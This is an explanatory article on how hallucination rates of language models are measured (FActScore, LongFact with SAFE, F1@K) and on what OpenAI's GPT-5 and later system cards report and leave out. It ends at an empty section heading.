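# Reported hallucination rates of frontier AI models in long answers

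## What is a claim-level hallucination rate?

A claim-level hallucination rate is the share of factual statements in an AI model's answers that a checker finds false or unsupported. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish these rates for their new models, and outside researchers compute their own. The procedures for computing these rates have many settings, which determine what each rate measures.

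"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions, because when uncertain they sometimes guess and give a plausible but wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty. The paper attributes this to training and testing procedures that reward guessing over saying "I don't know". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with text the user supplied, and uses "factuality" for correctness against the outside world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo, it is wrong but has not hallucinated under this definition. The methods below compare statements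 with Wikipedia or the web without making this distinction, so the out-of-date answer counts as an error.

Grading is fairly easy when the question has a short answer, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. A page-long biography is harder to grade because it usually mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Marking a whole answer wrong for one error discards most of what a reader would want to know. In the paper's illustration, an answer with two thirds of its statements right and another with a tenth right would both score zero. A middle label such as "partly supported" has limited value because people disagree about what it covers.

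Researchers therefore grade individual claims. A claim is a single factual statement from an answer, small enough to be true or false on its own. (Many papers call it an atomic fact or atomic claim.) The claim-level hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated. Some sources report a response-level hallucination rate, which is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error, or at least one major error. The two rates can differ greatly for the same set of answers.

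Getting from a model to a claim-level rate takes four steps, which together make up a pipeline:

1. Choose prompts that call for long factual answers, and collect the model's answers.
2. Split each answer into claims. The model or procedure that does this is the extractor.
3. Check each claim against evidence. The model that does this is the grader.
4. Average the verdicts into one number.

### FActScore

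Min and colleagues built the pipeline that most later ones resemble. FActScore refers to both their method and their set of biography prompts, and researchers often use one without the other. For example, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the prompts with their own checker in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

Each prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Min and colleagues drew 183 names from Wikidata, all of people with Wikipedia pages, and spread them over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well. They filtered out answers that were refusals.

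InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, then split each sentence into claims, and human annotators corrected the result. For example, a sentence listing three television shows in which the singer Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared yielded eight claims. Some were about her ("She has appeared in ASAP") and some were about the shows ("ASAP is a TV show").

A second group of annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Of the eight Garcia claims, four were supported and two were not. The other two were irrelevant because they described shows, and nothing in Wikipedia indicated that she had appeared in them. The sentence scores 4 out of 8 if the irrelevant claims are counted, or 4 out of 6 if they are excluded.

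The formula is short:

score of one answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

FActScore of a model = average of those scores over the answers it did not decline

Claims within an answer count equally, whether they concern a birthplace or a prison sentence, and so do answers, however many claims they contain. Subtracting the result from 100% gives a claim-level hallucination rate in the "unsupported" sense.

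Because the score leaves out declined answers, a model that declines the harder biographies tends to look more accurate. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT under 1%, so their averages cover different sets of people. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the share of prompts answered and the average number of claims alongside the score.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes its code in detail. The code splits the answer into sentences and gives each one to an extractor, along with worked examples of how to break a sentence into claims. For each claim, a search tool retrieves the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia. A grader then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the score is the proportion of claims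 it marks true. The worked examples suit biographies, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls the extraction method inapplicable to other domains.

The code that Min (2023) released also penalises short answers, which the paper's formula does not. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) gives the reason for the penalty, which is that an answer consisting of one correct claim would otherwise score 100%. The code multiplies the score of an answer with n claims by exp(1 − 10/n) when n is 10 or fewer. This factor is 1 at ten claims, 0.78 at eight and 0.37 at five. The penalty is on by default, but users can switch it off, and the code also returns the unpenalised score.

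When an answer is short, the penalty means that subtracting the score from 100% doesn't give the hallucination rate. An answer of five claims, all of them true, gets a penalised score of 37%, but its hallucination rate is 0%, not 63%. The penalty doesn't affect ordinary biographies of 30 or 40 claims, but it could matter a good deal for a model that answers in two sentences.

These scores are now out of date. In the human-checked test of 2023, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. GPT-4's biographies from the same year scored 73.1% with one automatic grader and 59.9% with another. Lage and Ostermann checked the same texts with newer open models and got 50.1%.

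The human-checked figures include irrelevant claims in the denominator. Based on the paper's label counts, dropping those claims would raise the three scores to roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI would gain the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its share of claims without support would fall from 28.5% to about 15%, even though the answers and labels would stay the same.

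### LongFact and SAFE

Biographies are a narrow test, and Wikipedia is a limited source. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of prompts on a wider range of topics, and SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method for checking claims against a wider range of sources.

A language model wrote LongFact's 2,280 prompts one topic at a time, across 38 topics. Half of them, LongFact-Concepts, ask about ideas within a topic, and the other half, LongFact-Objects, ask about particular things. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, used the same method to make training prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo write 30 for each topic. When they tested models on LongFact-Objects, they also followed SAFE in adding a request for as many details and examples as possible. This request produces much longer answers than most users would get by default, which gives a model more chances to make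 errors.

SAFE starts, as FActScore does, by splitting the answer into claims. Zhao and colleagues set out what follows.

Each claim is first rewritten to be self-contained. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked without the film's name, and FActScore's automatic checker has to judge such claims as they stand. Recent extractors seem to produce self-contained claims fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Thirteen of the claims still needed surrounding context, one misreported the answer, and three claims that should have been extracted were missing.

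SAFE then applies a relevance filter, which removes claims that do not bear on the question. This is the most disputed part of SAFE. Zhao and colleagues found no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined, and they left the filter out of their own checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeats an older objection that the filter also removes a significant number of claims that a grader could have checked. Removed claims are excluded from the calculation, so the measured error rate rises if the filter mostly removes background statements that are probably true, and falls if it mostly removes doubtful asides. Readers cannot tell from the final percentage which of these has happened.

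For each surviving claim, SAFE uses a language model to write Google queries, five by default, reading the results of each before writing the next. The model then labels the claim supported or not supported based on the results. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another, compared with well under a minute and two cents for FActScore. However, SAFE agreed with their human raters noticeably more often.

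### "False" and "not supported by this source"

Neither method has a label that means "false". Min and colleagues chose to judge whether a given source supports a claim, because sources conflict and users trust different ones. Their "not supported" label therefore covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it never mentions.

In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia, for example by giving the wrong year for a change of citizenship. Another seven were missing from a Wikipedia page that probably would have mentioned them if they were true. Five were matters of opinion, one was irrelevant, one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and three were annotator mistakes.

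A claim's absence from Wikipedia is weaker evidence that it is false when the person is obscure, because obscure people's pages have less detail. So Min and colleagues searched the whole web for another 30 unsupported claims, taken from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, and found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page left out. The sample is small, so the result is compatible with a true share from about 2% to 27%, and the other 27 claims are unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

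The automatic version checks claims against an even narrower source, the page of the person in question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because the director is named on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

A source can also support a claim that is arguably false. Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed over whether "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" was a supported claim. The title of Wikipedia's article on Fischer includes "(inventor)" because of the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about forty years earlier, and Fischer commercialised the device.

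Searching the web, as SAFE does, narrows the gap between unsupported and false claims but doesn't close it, because a few failed searches don't refute a claim. Descriptions of the method tend to blur this distinction. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE as judging "support or refutation", while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same kind of score, counts supported and not-supported claims. The second wording is accurate. If the grader is perfect and the source has no mistakes, the share of false claims can be no higher than the share of unsupported ones. How much lower it is depends on how much the source covers.

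### F1@K

A model can get a very low hallucination rate by writing very little. It makes the one statement it is surest of and stops. FActScore's length penalty is a crude guard against this, and Wei and colleagues introduced a more systematic one, called F1@K. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of unsupported ones. Then:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall@K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

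F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K), or 0 if S is 0

Precision is the share of stated claims that have support, so it equals one minus the hallucination rate. Recall is the number of facts the answer supplies as a share of K, the number wanted. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A model's score is its average F1@K across its answers.

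Recall usually means the fraction of a complete list of correct items that was found, so the name is slightly generous here. An open question has no such list, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges, so K stands in for it. The measure counts an answer's supported claims, regardless of which ones they are. Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England whose claims hold up, but it never explains how she was restored to the line of succession and became queen. Adding minor true details would raise its recall@K without supplying that explanation.

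Evaluators also choose K themselves. Evaluations on LongFact often use 64, Huang and Chen use 100, and Bang and colleagues use 32 for questions that need only a paragraph or so. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in each domain, so K depends on which models are included. An F1 score is close to meaningless without its K, and even with K, it cannot be converted back into a hallucination rate. In Bang and colleagues' test, for example, two Claude models from 2024 tied at an F1@32 of 58.5%, but about 35% of one model's claims had no support in Wikipedia, compared with 43% for the other, which wrote more.

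### One answer, three rates

Graders cannot always reach a verdict on a claim, because the search may return nothing useful or the sources may disagree. How to handle these undecided claims is a matter of convention, and the choice can change the rate a lot.

Take an answer with 20 claims. The grader finds 17 supported and 2 false, and cannot decide about 1.

| The undecided claim | Errors | Claims counted | Claim-level hallucination rate |
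| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| counts as no error | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| counts as an error | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| drops out | 2 | 19 | 10.5% |

Counting the one undecided claim in twenty as false raises the number of errors by half. The difference between the first two rows always equals the share of undecided claims, so if a developer reports a 2% rate without disclosing that 3% of claims were undecided, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 5%. At the response level, the answer counts as faulty under all three conventions because it contains two false claims.

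FActScore's automatic version has no undecided label. Its grader must mark every claim true or false, so the results don't show which claims were doubtful. Other pipelines have an undecided label but count those claims as errors. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the grader can label a claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the claim's favour. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives a claim half a point if it is partially supported and nothing if it is uncertain or unsupported. For whole answers, it gives an uncertain verdict a quarter of a point, and according to the paper, the two scales are not directly comparable.

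Counting undecided claims as errors is easy to defend in some settings. Bang and colleagues do this in a test of short questions. They wrote every question from a Wikipedia passage, so they knew an answer existed, and an answer their grader could not verify was very likely wrong. An open request for a biography comes with no such assurance, so the same rule will count some true statements about obscure matters as errors.

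The 20-claim answer also shows that F1@K can change with K even when the answer and verdicts stay the same. If the undecided claim counts as unsupported, precision is 17/20, or 0.85. With K at 64, recall is 17/64, or about 0.27, and F1@64 is about 0.40. With K at 17, recall is 1 and F1@17 is about 0.92.

At K = 64, the errors have little effect on the score. If the model corrected all three unsupported claims, so that all 20 had support, F1@64 would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. If it instead left them alone and added 20 more claims of the same quality, F1@64 would rise to 0.65, although the hallucination rate would still be 15% and the number of unsupported claims would rise from three to six.

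## What did the GPT-5 system card report?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, along with a system card, a document that reports a developer's safety and capability tests of a new model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is probably the fullest public account of how a developer measures a claim-level hallucination rate, because it includes the grader's instructions word for word.

GPT-5 is a group of models. gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, answers quickly. gpt-5-thinking is the successor to o3, and both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. gpt-5-thinking also has two smaller versions, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which succeeded o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking-nano.

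OpenAI tested long answers on public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and separately on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The gpt-5-thinking model had a hallucination rate of about 1% on the public prompts and 4.5% on the ChatGPT-style prompts.

### How the public-prompt test works

The prompts come from LongFact-Concepts, LongFact-Objects and FActScore's biographies. o3 serves as both extractor and grader.

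As the extractor, o3 reads the prompt and the whole answer and lists the factual claims, including each repeated claim only once. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence about the real world, so the events of a poem or story don't count. To be relevant, a claim's subject only has to be related to something in the prompt. In the worked example, a two-sentence answer to "Who is Barack Obama?" yields six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. According to the instructions, a real answer may contain up to 100 claims.

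The claims then go in batches of ten to other instances of o3, along with the prompt and the full answer. Each instance searches the web up to three times per claim and marks the claim true, false or unsure. It must supply links and excerpts as evidence, and should choose "unsure" when a claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive.

The grader is instructed not to count an error if the evidence contradicts a claim as o3 rewrote it but not the original answer. This protects the tested model from o3's mistakes in extracting claims. FActScore's automatic grader never sees the answer, so it can't detect when a claim was extracted incorrectly.

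For tests without web browsing, OpenAI also tells the grader to ignore statements about what the web contains. If the model writes "no reliable information is available" about a person, the grader does not count this as an error, even if it is false.

### Claims marked "unsure"

OpenAI does not say how it counted the claims that o3 marked unsure. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which OpenAI posted the same day, describes the measure as the "fraction of factually incorrect claims". Unsure claims therefore presumably don't count as errors, but they may or may not be included in the total number of claims.

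Excluding claims marked unsure from the denominator hardly changes rates this low. With 7 false claims and 50 marked unsure in 1,000, the rate is 0.70% counting the unsure claims and 0.74% excluding them.

The low rates also suggest that claims o3 was unsure about were not counted as errors. Otherwise, a rate of 0.7% would mean that o3 was unsure about fewer than one claim in a hundred, and human checkers are unsure far more often. In *VERISCORE*, three annotators checked 320 claims from models' answers against up to ten Google results per claim. They found 55% of the claims supported and 2.8% contradicted, and could not settle the other 42%. o3 can run further searches, so it should settle many more, but it is unlikely to settle nearly all of them. The published rates therefore most likely include only claims that o3 found to be false, and leave out an unknown number that it was unsure about.

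Counted *VERISCORE*'s own way, with unsettled claims as errors, the same 320 claims have an error rate of 45% instead of 2.8%.

### Differences from FActScore and LongFact

OpenAI describes its claim-level error rates as "following FActScore and LongFact". It also grades individual claims, but much of the rest of its method differs from theirs.

| | FActScore's automatic method | LongFact with SAFE | GPT-5 system card |
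| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google results, five queries per claim by default | the web, at most three searches per claim |
| What the grader sees | the claim and retrieved passages | the claim and search results | the claim, the prompt and the full answer |
| What counts as an error | a claim without support | a claim without support | apparently, only a claim marked false |
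| Declined answers | left out | score 0, since they supply no facts | not stated |
| Main result | average share of supported claims | F1@K | hallucination rate |

The definition of an error probably matters most. FActScore counts a claim against the model if Wikipedia never mentions it, while the grader in OpenAI's test needs evidence that the claim is wrong. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person that no web page confirms or denies, OpenAI's grader may well mark it "unsure" and not count it as a hallucination. So gpt-5-thinking's 1.0% on the FActScore prompts can't be compared with the roughly 27% of GPT-4's claims that lacked Wikipedia support in 2023. The newer model may well be much more accurate, but part of the gap comes from the change of method.

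OpenAI also dropped recall, so its test does not penalize answers that make few claims. For the public prompts, OpenAI does not report the number of claims per answer or the share of prompts answered. Min and colleagues wanted both figures reported alongside any such score.

The prompts may also differ slightly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, which shifted scores by about 19 points for identical model weights. OpenAI presumably used the published prompts, but it doesn't say how many, or whether it added SAFE's request for as many details as possible.

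Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly and list LongFact among the benchmarks that can't measure it, because outdated knowledge counts as an error there. This objection is weaker when the model can look things up.

### Results on public prompts with browsing on

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's chart. They show the share of the tested model's claims that o3 marked false when the model could search the web. Claims o3 marked as unsure apparently don't count as errors.

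| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The rates for gpt-5-thinking are about six times lower than those for o3. The system card describes this as "over 5 times fewer factual errors", and the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), as "about six times fewer" hallucinations. A rate six times lower means six times fewer errors only if both models make the same number of claims, and OpenAI doesn't report the claim counts for this test.

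Model size made little difference, except that the nano did clearly worse than the larger GPT-5 models, mostly on particular things and people. The mini did as well as the full model, and o4-mini did better than o3 on all three sets. A plausible reason is that a model that can search depends less on what it has memorised, although the smaller models may also have written less. The chart has no figures for gpt-5-main, the model that answers most questions in ChatGPT.

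o3 was the grader, so it also graded its own answers. If it graded them too leniently, the true gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking would be larger than the table shows. Shared sources can also affect every row, because the tested models and the grader search the same web. If a popular page contains a mistake, a model can repeat it and the grader can then mark the claim as true.

### Results on ChatGPT prompts

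For the other test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing on. A grading model with web access checked for minor and major errors. OpenAI doesn't name the grader or publish its instructions, but reports that humans agreed with 75% of the grader's verdicts.

OpenAI reported the figures in the first three columns below, and the last column is calculated from them. For gpt-5-thinking, an average answer has 7.2 correct claims, which are 95.5% of the total. That makes about 7.5 claims per answer, of which 0.34 are incorrect.

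| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The calculation assumes that every claim is either correct or incorrect, and that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 refers to the percentage of claims "across responses", which is consistent with pooling.

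These figures suggest that the newer models don't look more accurate only because they say less. gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims per answer than o3 but 70% fewer incorrect ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, read the chart the same way and called the change "substantial progress". The trade-off was less favorable for gpt-5-main, which made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and 38% fewer incorrect ones.

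In its launch post, OpenAI overstated the reduction in responses containing errors. It wrote that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain "a factual error", and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 was thinking. The corresponding reductions in the system card, 44% and 78%, are for responses with major errors only.

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of answers with any error at all, but we can estimate it roughly. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 70% of o3's would contain at least one error. That is a reduction of about 58%, well short of 80%. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true shares are probably lower.

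### Why about 1% on one test and 4.5% on the other?

OpenAI doesn't discuss the gap, but it does say that the prompts differ and that the rate on ChatGPT prompts includes minor errors. The explanations below are inferences.

Answer length could account for most of the difference. An average of 0.34 incorrect claims per answer is a rate of 4.5% if answers contain 7.5 claims, but 0.7% if they contain 46. That length is realistic for LongFact, since *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* counted about 46 claims per answer from a small Llama model. If gpt-5-thinking's LongFact answers were similarly long, each would contain about as many false claims as a typical ChatGPT answer.

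Long answers also contain many easy claims, such as that Barack Obama is a politician, and the model largely chooses which facts to include. When a ChatGPT user asks whether a particular phone works with a particular charger, the user has chosen the fact. The subjects probably matter too, since LongFact's topics and FActScore's notable people tend to be well documented online, while ChatGPT users ask about anything. "Browsing on" only means that a model could search, and it may search less often for a passing remark in a conversation than for a detailed biography.

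The graders may also differ in strictness. On public prompts, o3 marks a claim false only if it finds evidence against both the claim and the answer. The grading instructions for the ChatGPT test are unpublished, so its grader may mark claims false more readily.

gpt-5-thinking's advantage over o3 also shrinks from about sixfold on public prompts to less than threefold on ChatGPT prompts. Training could explain this, because OpenAI says it "especially focused" on open-ended, fact-seeking prompts, which are what LongFact and FActScore contain. False alarms could explain it as well. Suppose the ChatGPT grader wrongly flags just under 3% of claims, whichever model wrote them. The true rates would then be about 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 9.8% for o3, which is a sixfold difference again. OpenAI's staff looked at cases where the grader and humans disagreed and concluded that the grader tended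 to catch more real errors, which is some evidence against false alarms on that scale.

For everyday use of ChatGPT in 2025, 4.5% is the more relevant figure, because its prompts resemble what people actually asked.

### What the system card leaves out

Besides the treatment of unsure claims, OpenAI does not report:

- how many prompts or claims either test used
- any error margins for these rates, although it gives 95% intervals for other tests in the same document
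- whether the rates on public prompts are averages over answers or over all claims together (the charts are titled only "Average Hallucination Rate")
- how often each model declined to answer
- what separates a major error from a minor one
- any human check of o3 as the grader of the public prompts, since the 75% agreement is for the grader of the ChatGPT prompts.

The system card does not give sample sizes, which makes small differences hard to interpret. LongFact-Concepts has 1,140 prompts. If OpenAI used all of them and each answer had 46 claims, the 95% margin on a rate of 0.7% would be about ±0.07 percentage points. With 100 prompts, it would be about ±0.24 points. Both margins would be wider if errors were clustered. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is too large to be sampling error in either case, but the difference between gpt-5-thinking-mini's 0.6% and gpt-5-thinking's 0.7%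 means very little.

OpenAI published two different hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking on the FActScore prompts with browsing off. The GPT-5 system card reports 3.7%, while OpenAI's post for developers from the same day reports 2.8%. The post specifies high reasoning effort, but the card doesn't specify an effort level for this test, so the difference could come from a different setting or from chance.

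Outsiders with access to o3 could repeat the public-prompt test fairly closely using the printed instructions, but they can't repeat the ChatGPT test because its prompts and its grader's instructions are private.

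## What has OpenAI reported since GPT-5?

OpenAI has reported hallucination results for most of its main models since GPT-5, but it has changed the test several times. The system cards for these models no longer give rates on LongFact and FActScore prompts. In early 2026 OpenAI switched from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use to conversations in which a user had reported a factual error. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it counted faulty responses instead of false claims. Nearly every model did better than its predecessor on the test OpenAI used at the time, but OpenAI did not report the same measure for the whole period from 2025 to late 2026.

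The table gives the results as OpenAI stated them in system cards and announcements.

| Release | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Stated result | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | representative ChatGPT prompts | claims with an error; responses with a major error | on par or slightly better; under 1% of claims in five domains with browsing on | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking |
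| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | conversations flagged by users | false claims; responses with any error | claims 33% less likely to be false; responses 18% less likely to contain an error | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | conversations flagged by users | correct claims; responses with any error | claims 23% "more likely to be factually correct"; responses contain an error 3% less often | GPT-5.4 |
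| GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 | two prompt sets | false claims | 52.5% and 37.3% fewer | presumably GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | conversations flagged by users | responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error | slightly fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 version | factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | claims with an error; responses with any error | error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant |
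| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | conversations flagged by users | responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error | substantially fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-5.1 has no row of its own because its figures come from the GPT-5.2 card, where it is a comparison model. The table also leaves out two later documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again has a section on conversations flagged by users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

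From GPT-5.4 on, OpenAI states its results only as relative changes or verbal descriptions, and any absolute rates in the system cards are in charts. As with GPT-5, OpenAI doesn't say how it counts undecided claims, but it presumably doesn't count them as errors.

### The end of the public-prompt figures

None of the six system cards consulted for the table reports a rate on LongFact or FActScore prompts, so they don't update the rates of about 1% from August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations; OpenAI gave the 33% and 18% figures when it announced the model.

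OpenAI doesn't say why it stopped. The most likely reason is that its models' scores were too close to zero for the test to distinguish between them. It has dropped other tests for this reason, including two on prompt injection (hidden instructions in web pages or emails) that recent models had "saturated".

A low error rate makes progress hard to measure. OpenAI would need to check about 6,700 claims from each model to reliably detect a fall from 0.7% to 0.35%, assuming that errors are independent. It would need about 200 to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. The grader's mistakes also matter more at low rates. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of true claims, most of the errors counted in a 0.7% rate would be true claims, and even a model that made no errors would have a measured rate of about 0.5%.

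Harder prompts solve this problem, but they are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests in the table.

### GPT-5.2 and the restated GPT-5 figures

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, describes nearly the same test as the ChatGPT-style test in the GPT-5 card and uses the same two measures. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking is on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

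OpenAI also used a language model to select prompts in five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's claim-level hallucination rate was below 1% in each domain.

The card's text gives no other percentages. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the overall percentages, which the table lists next to GPT-5's original figures.

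| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These numbers fit OpenAI's description of the results, although a secondary report is weaker evidence than the charts. Aigazine also wrote that hallucinations had fallen by "roughly 30 to 40 percent", but its numbers give a wider range. GPT-5.2's claim-level rate was 27% below GPT-5's and 47% below GPT-5.1's, and its response-level rate was 21% below GPT-5's and 34% below GPT-5.1's.

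If the numbers are right, GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rate per claim fell by three quarters between the two cards, while the share of its responses with major errors rose by half. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of older models, so they "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. Slight variation doesn't explain a fourfold change, and a simple improvement in the model should have lowered both rates.

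A change in the number of claims per answer would explain more. In the original test, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, and the test as a whole had about seven incorrect claims for every answer with a major error. If that seven-to-one ratio still held, a 1.1% claim-level rate and a 7.3% response-level rate would imply about 47 claims per answer. OpenAI may have started splitting answers into smaller claims, or the answers may have become longer. Either change would lower the claim-level rate if most of the extra claims were easy to get right.

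Another possibility is that the grader stopped counting minor errors. The claim-level rate in the GPT-5 card explicitly included them, while the GPT-5.2 card mentions only "a factual error". If so, the number of claims could have stayed about the same, but almost every remaining error would have to be major, and almost every faulty answer would have to contain exactly one error. That seems less likely, though a mixture of the two changes is plausible.

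The rise in major-error responses could come from a stricter definition of "major" or from a harder sample of prompts, since what people ask ChatGPT changes over time. Neither of the explanations above accounts for it.

Rates from different system cards shouldn't be compared, even when the cards describe the test in almost the same words. Comparing GPT-5's rate in its own card with GPT-5.2's rate in the later card gives an 82% reduction in false claims, but using the later card's rates for both models gives a 27% reduction.

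### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company chose these conversations to focus on cases where errors harm the user's experience, and they are not representative of ChatGPT use.

Error rates on such prompts are a poor guide to everyday use, because the test only includes conversations in which a model has already made an error. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects the absolute rates to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". The size of the gap is unknown, since OpenAI doesn't report how often users flag errors. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few mistakes that sound right to a non-expert.

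The selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 200 of the same 1,000 prompts wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. If users flag all of the first model's errors and those 200 prompts become the test, the first model fails on all 200 and the second on only 100. The second model appears to make half as many errors, although both have an error rate of 20% on the full 1,000 prompts.

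The real effect should be smaller than in this example, because a model that answers a prompt again may avoid its earlier mistake, and because the flagged conversations come from several models. OpenAI doesn't name those models, so it's unclear how many of the conversations came from the comparison model in each card. But the bias favors the new model, because none of the flagged conversations can have come from it.

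### More accurate claims, nearly as many faulty responses

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% "more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

Read literally, the first result means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong. OpenAI probably meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is how it had described GPT-5.4's improvement.

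OpenAI attributes the gap between the two results to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more factual claims per response, but doesn't report how many more. If, for example, the number of claims rose by 30% while the rate of false claims fell by 23%, an average response would contain about as many false claims as before and more correct ones. That would be an improvement, but a smaller one than readers might expect from the 23% figure.

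Compounding the reductions OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gives GPT-5.5 a rate of false claims about 48% below GPT-5.2's, but only about 20% fewer responses with an error. This assumes that OpenAI used the same prompts and grader both times, which it doesn't confirm.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI adjusts for length when scoring HealthBench, a test of health answers, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. The card describes no such adjustment for hallucinations, although longer answers are also more likely to contain an error.

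### From claims to responses

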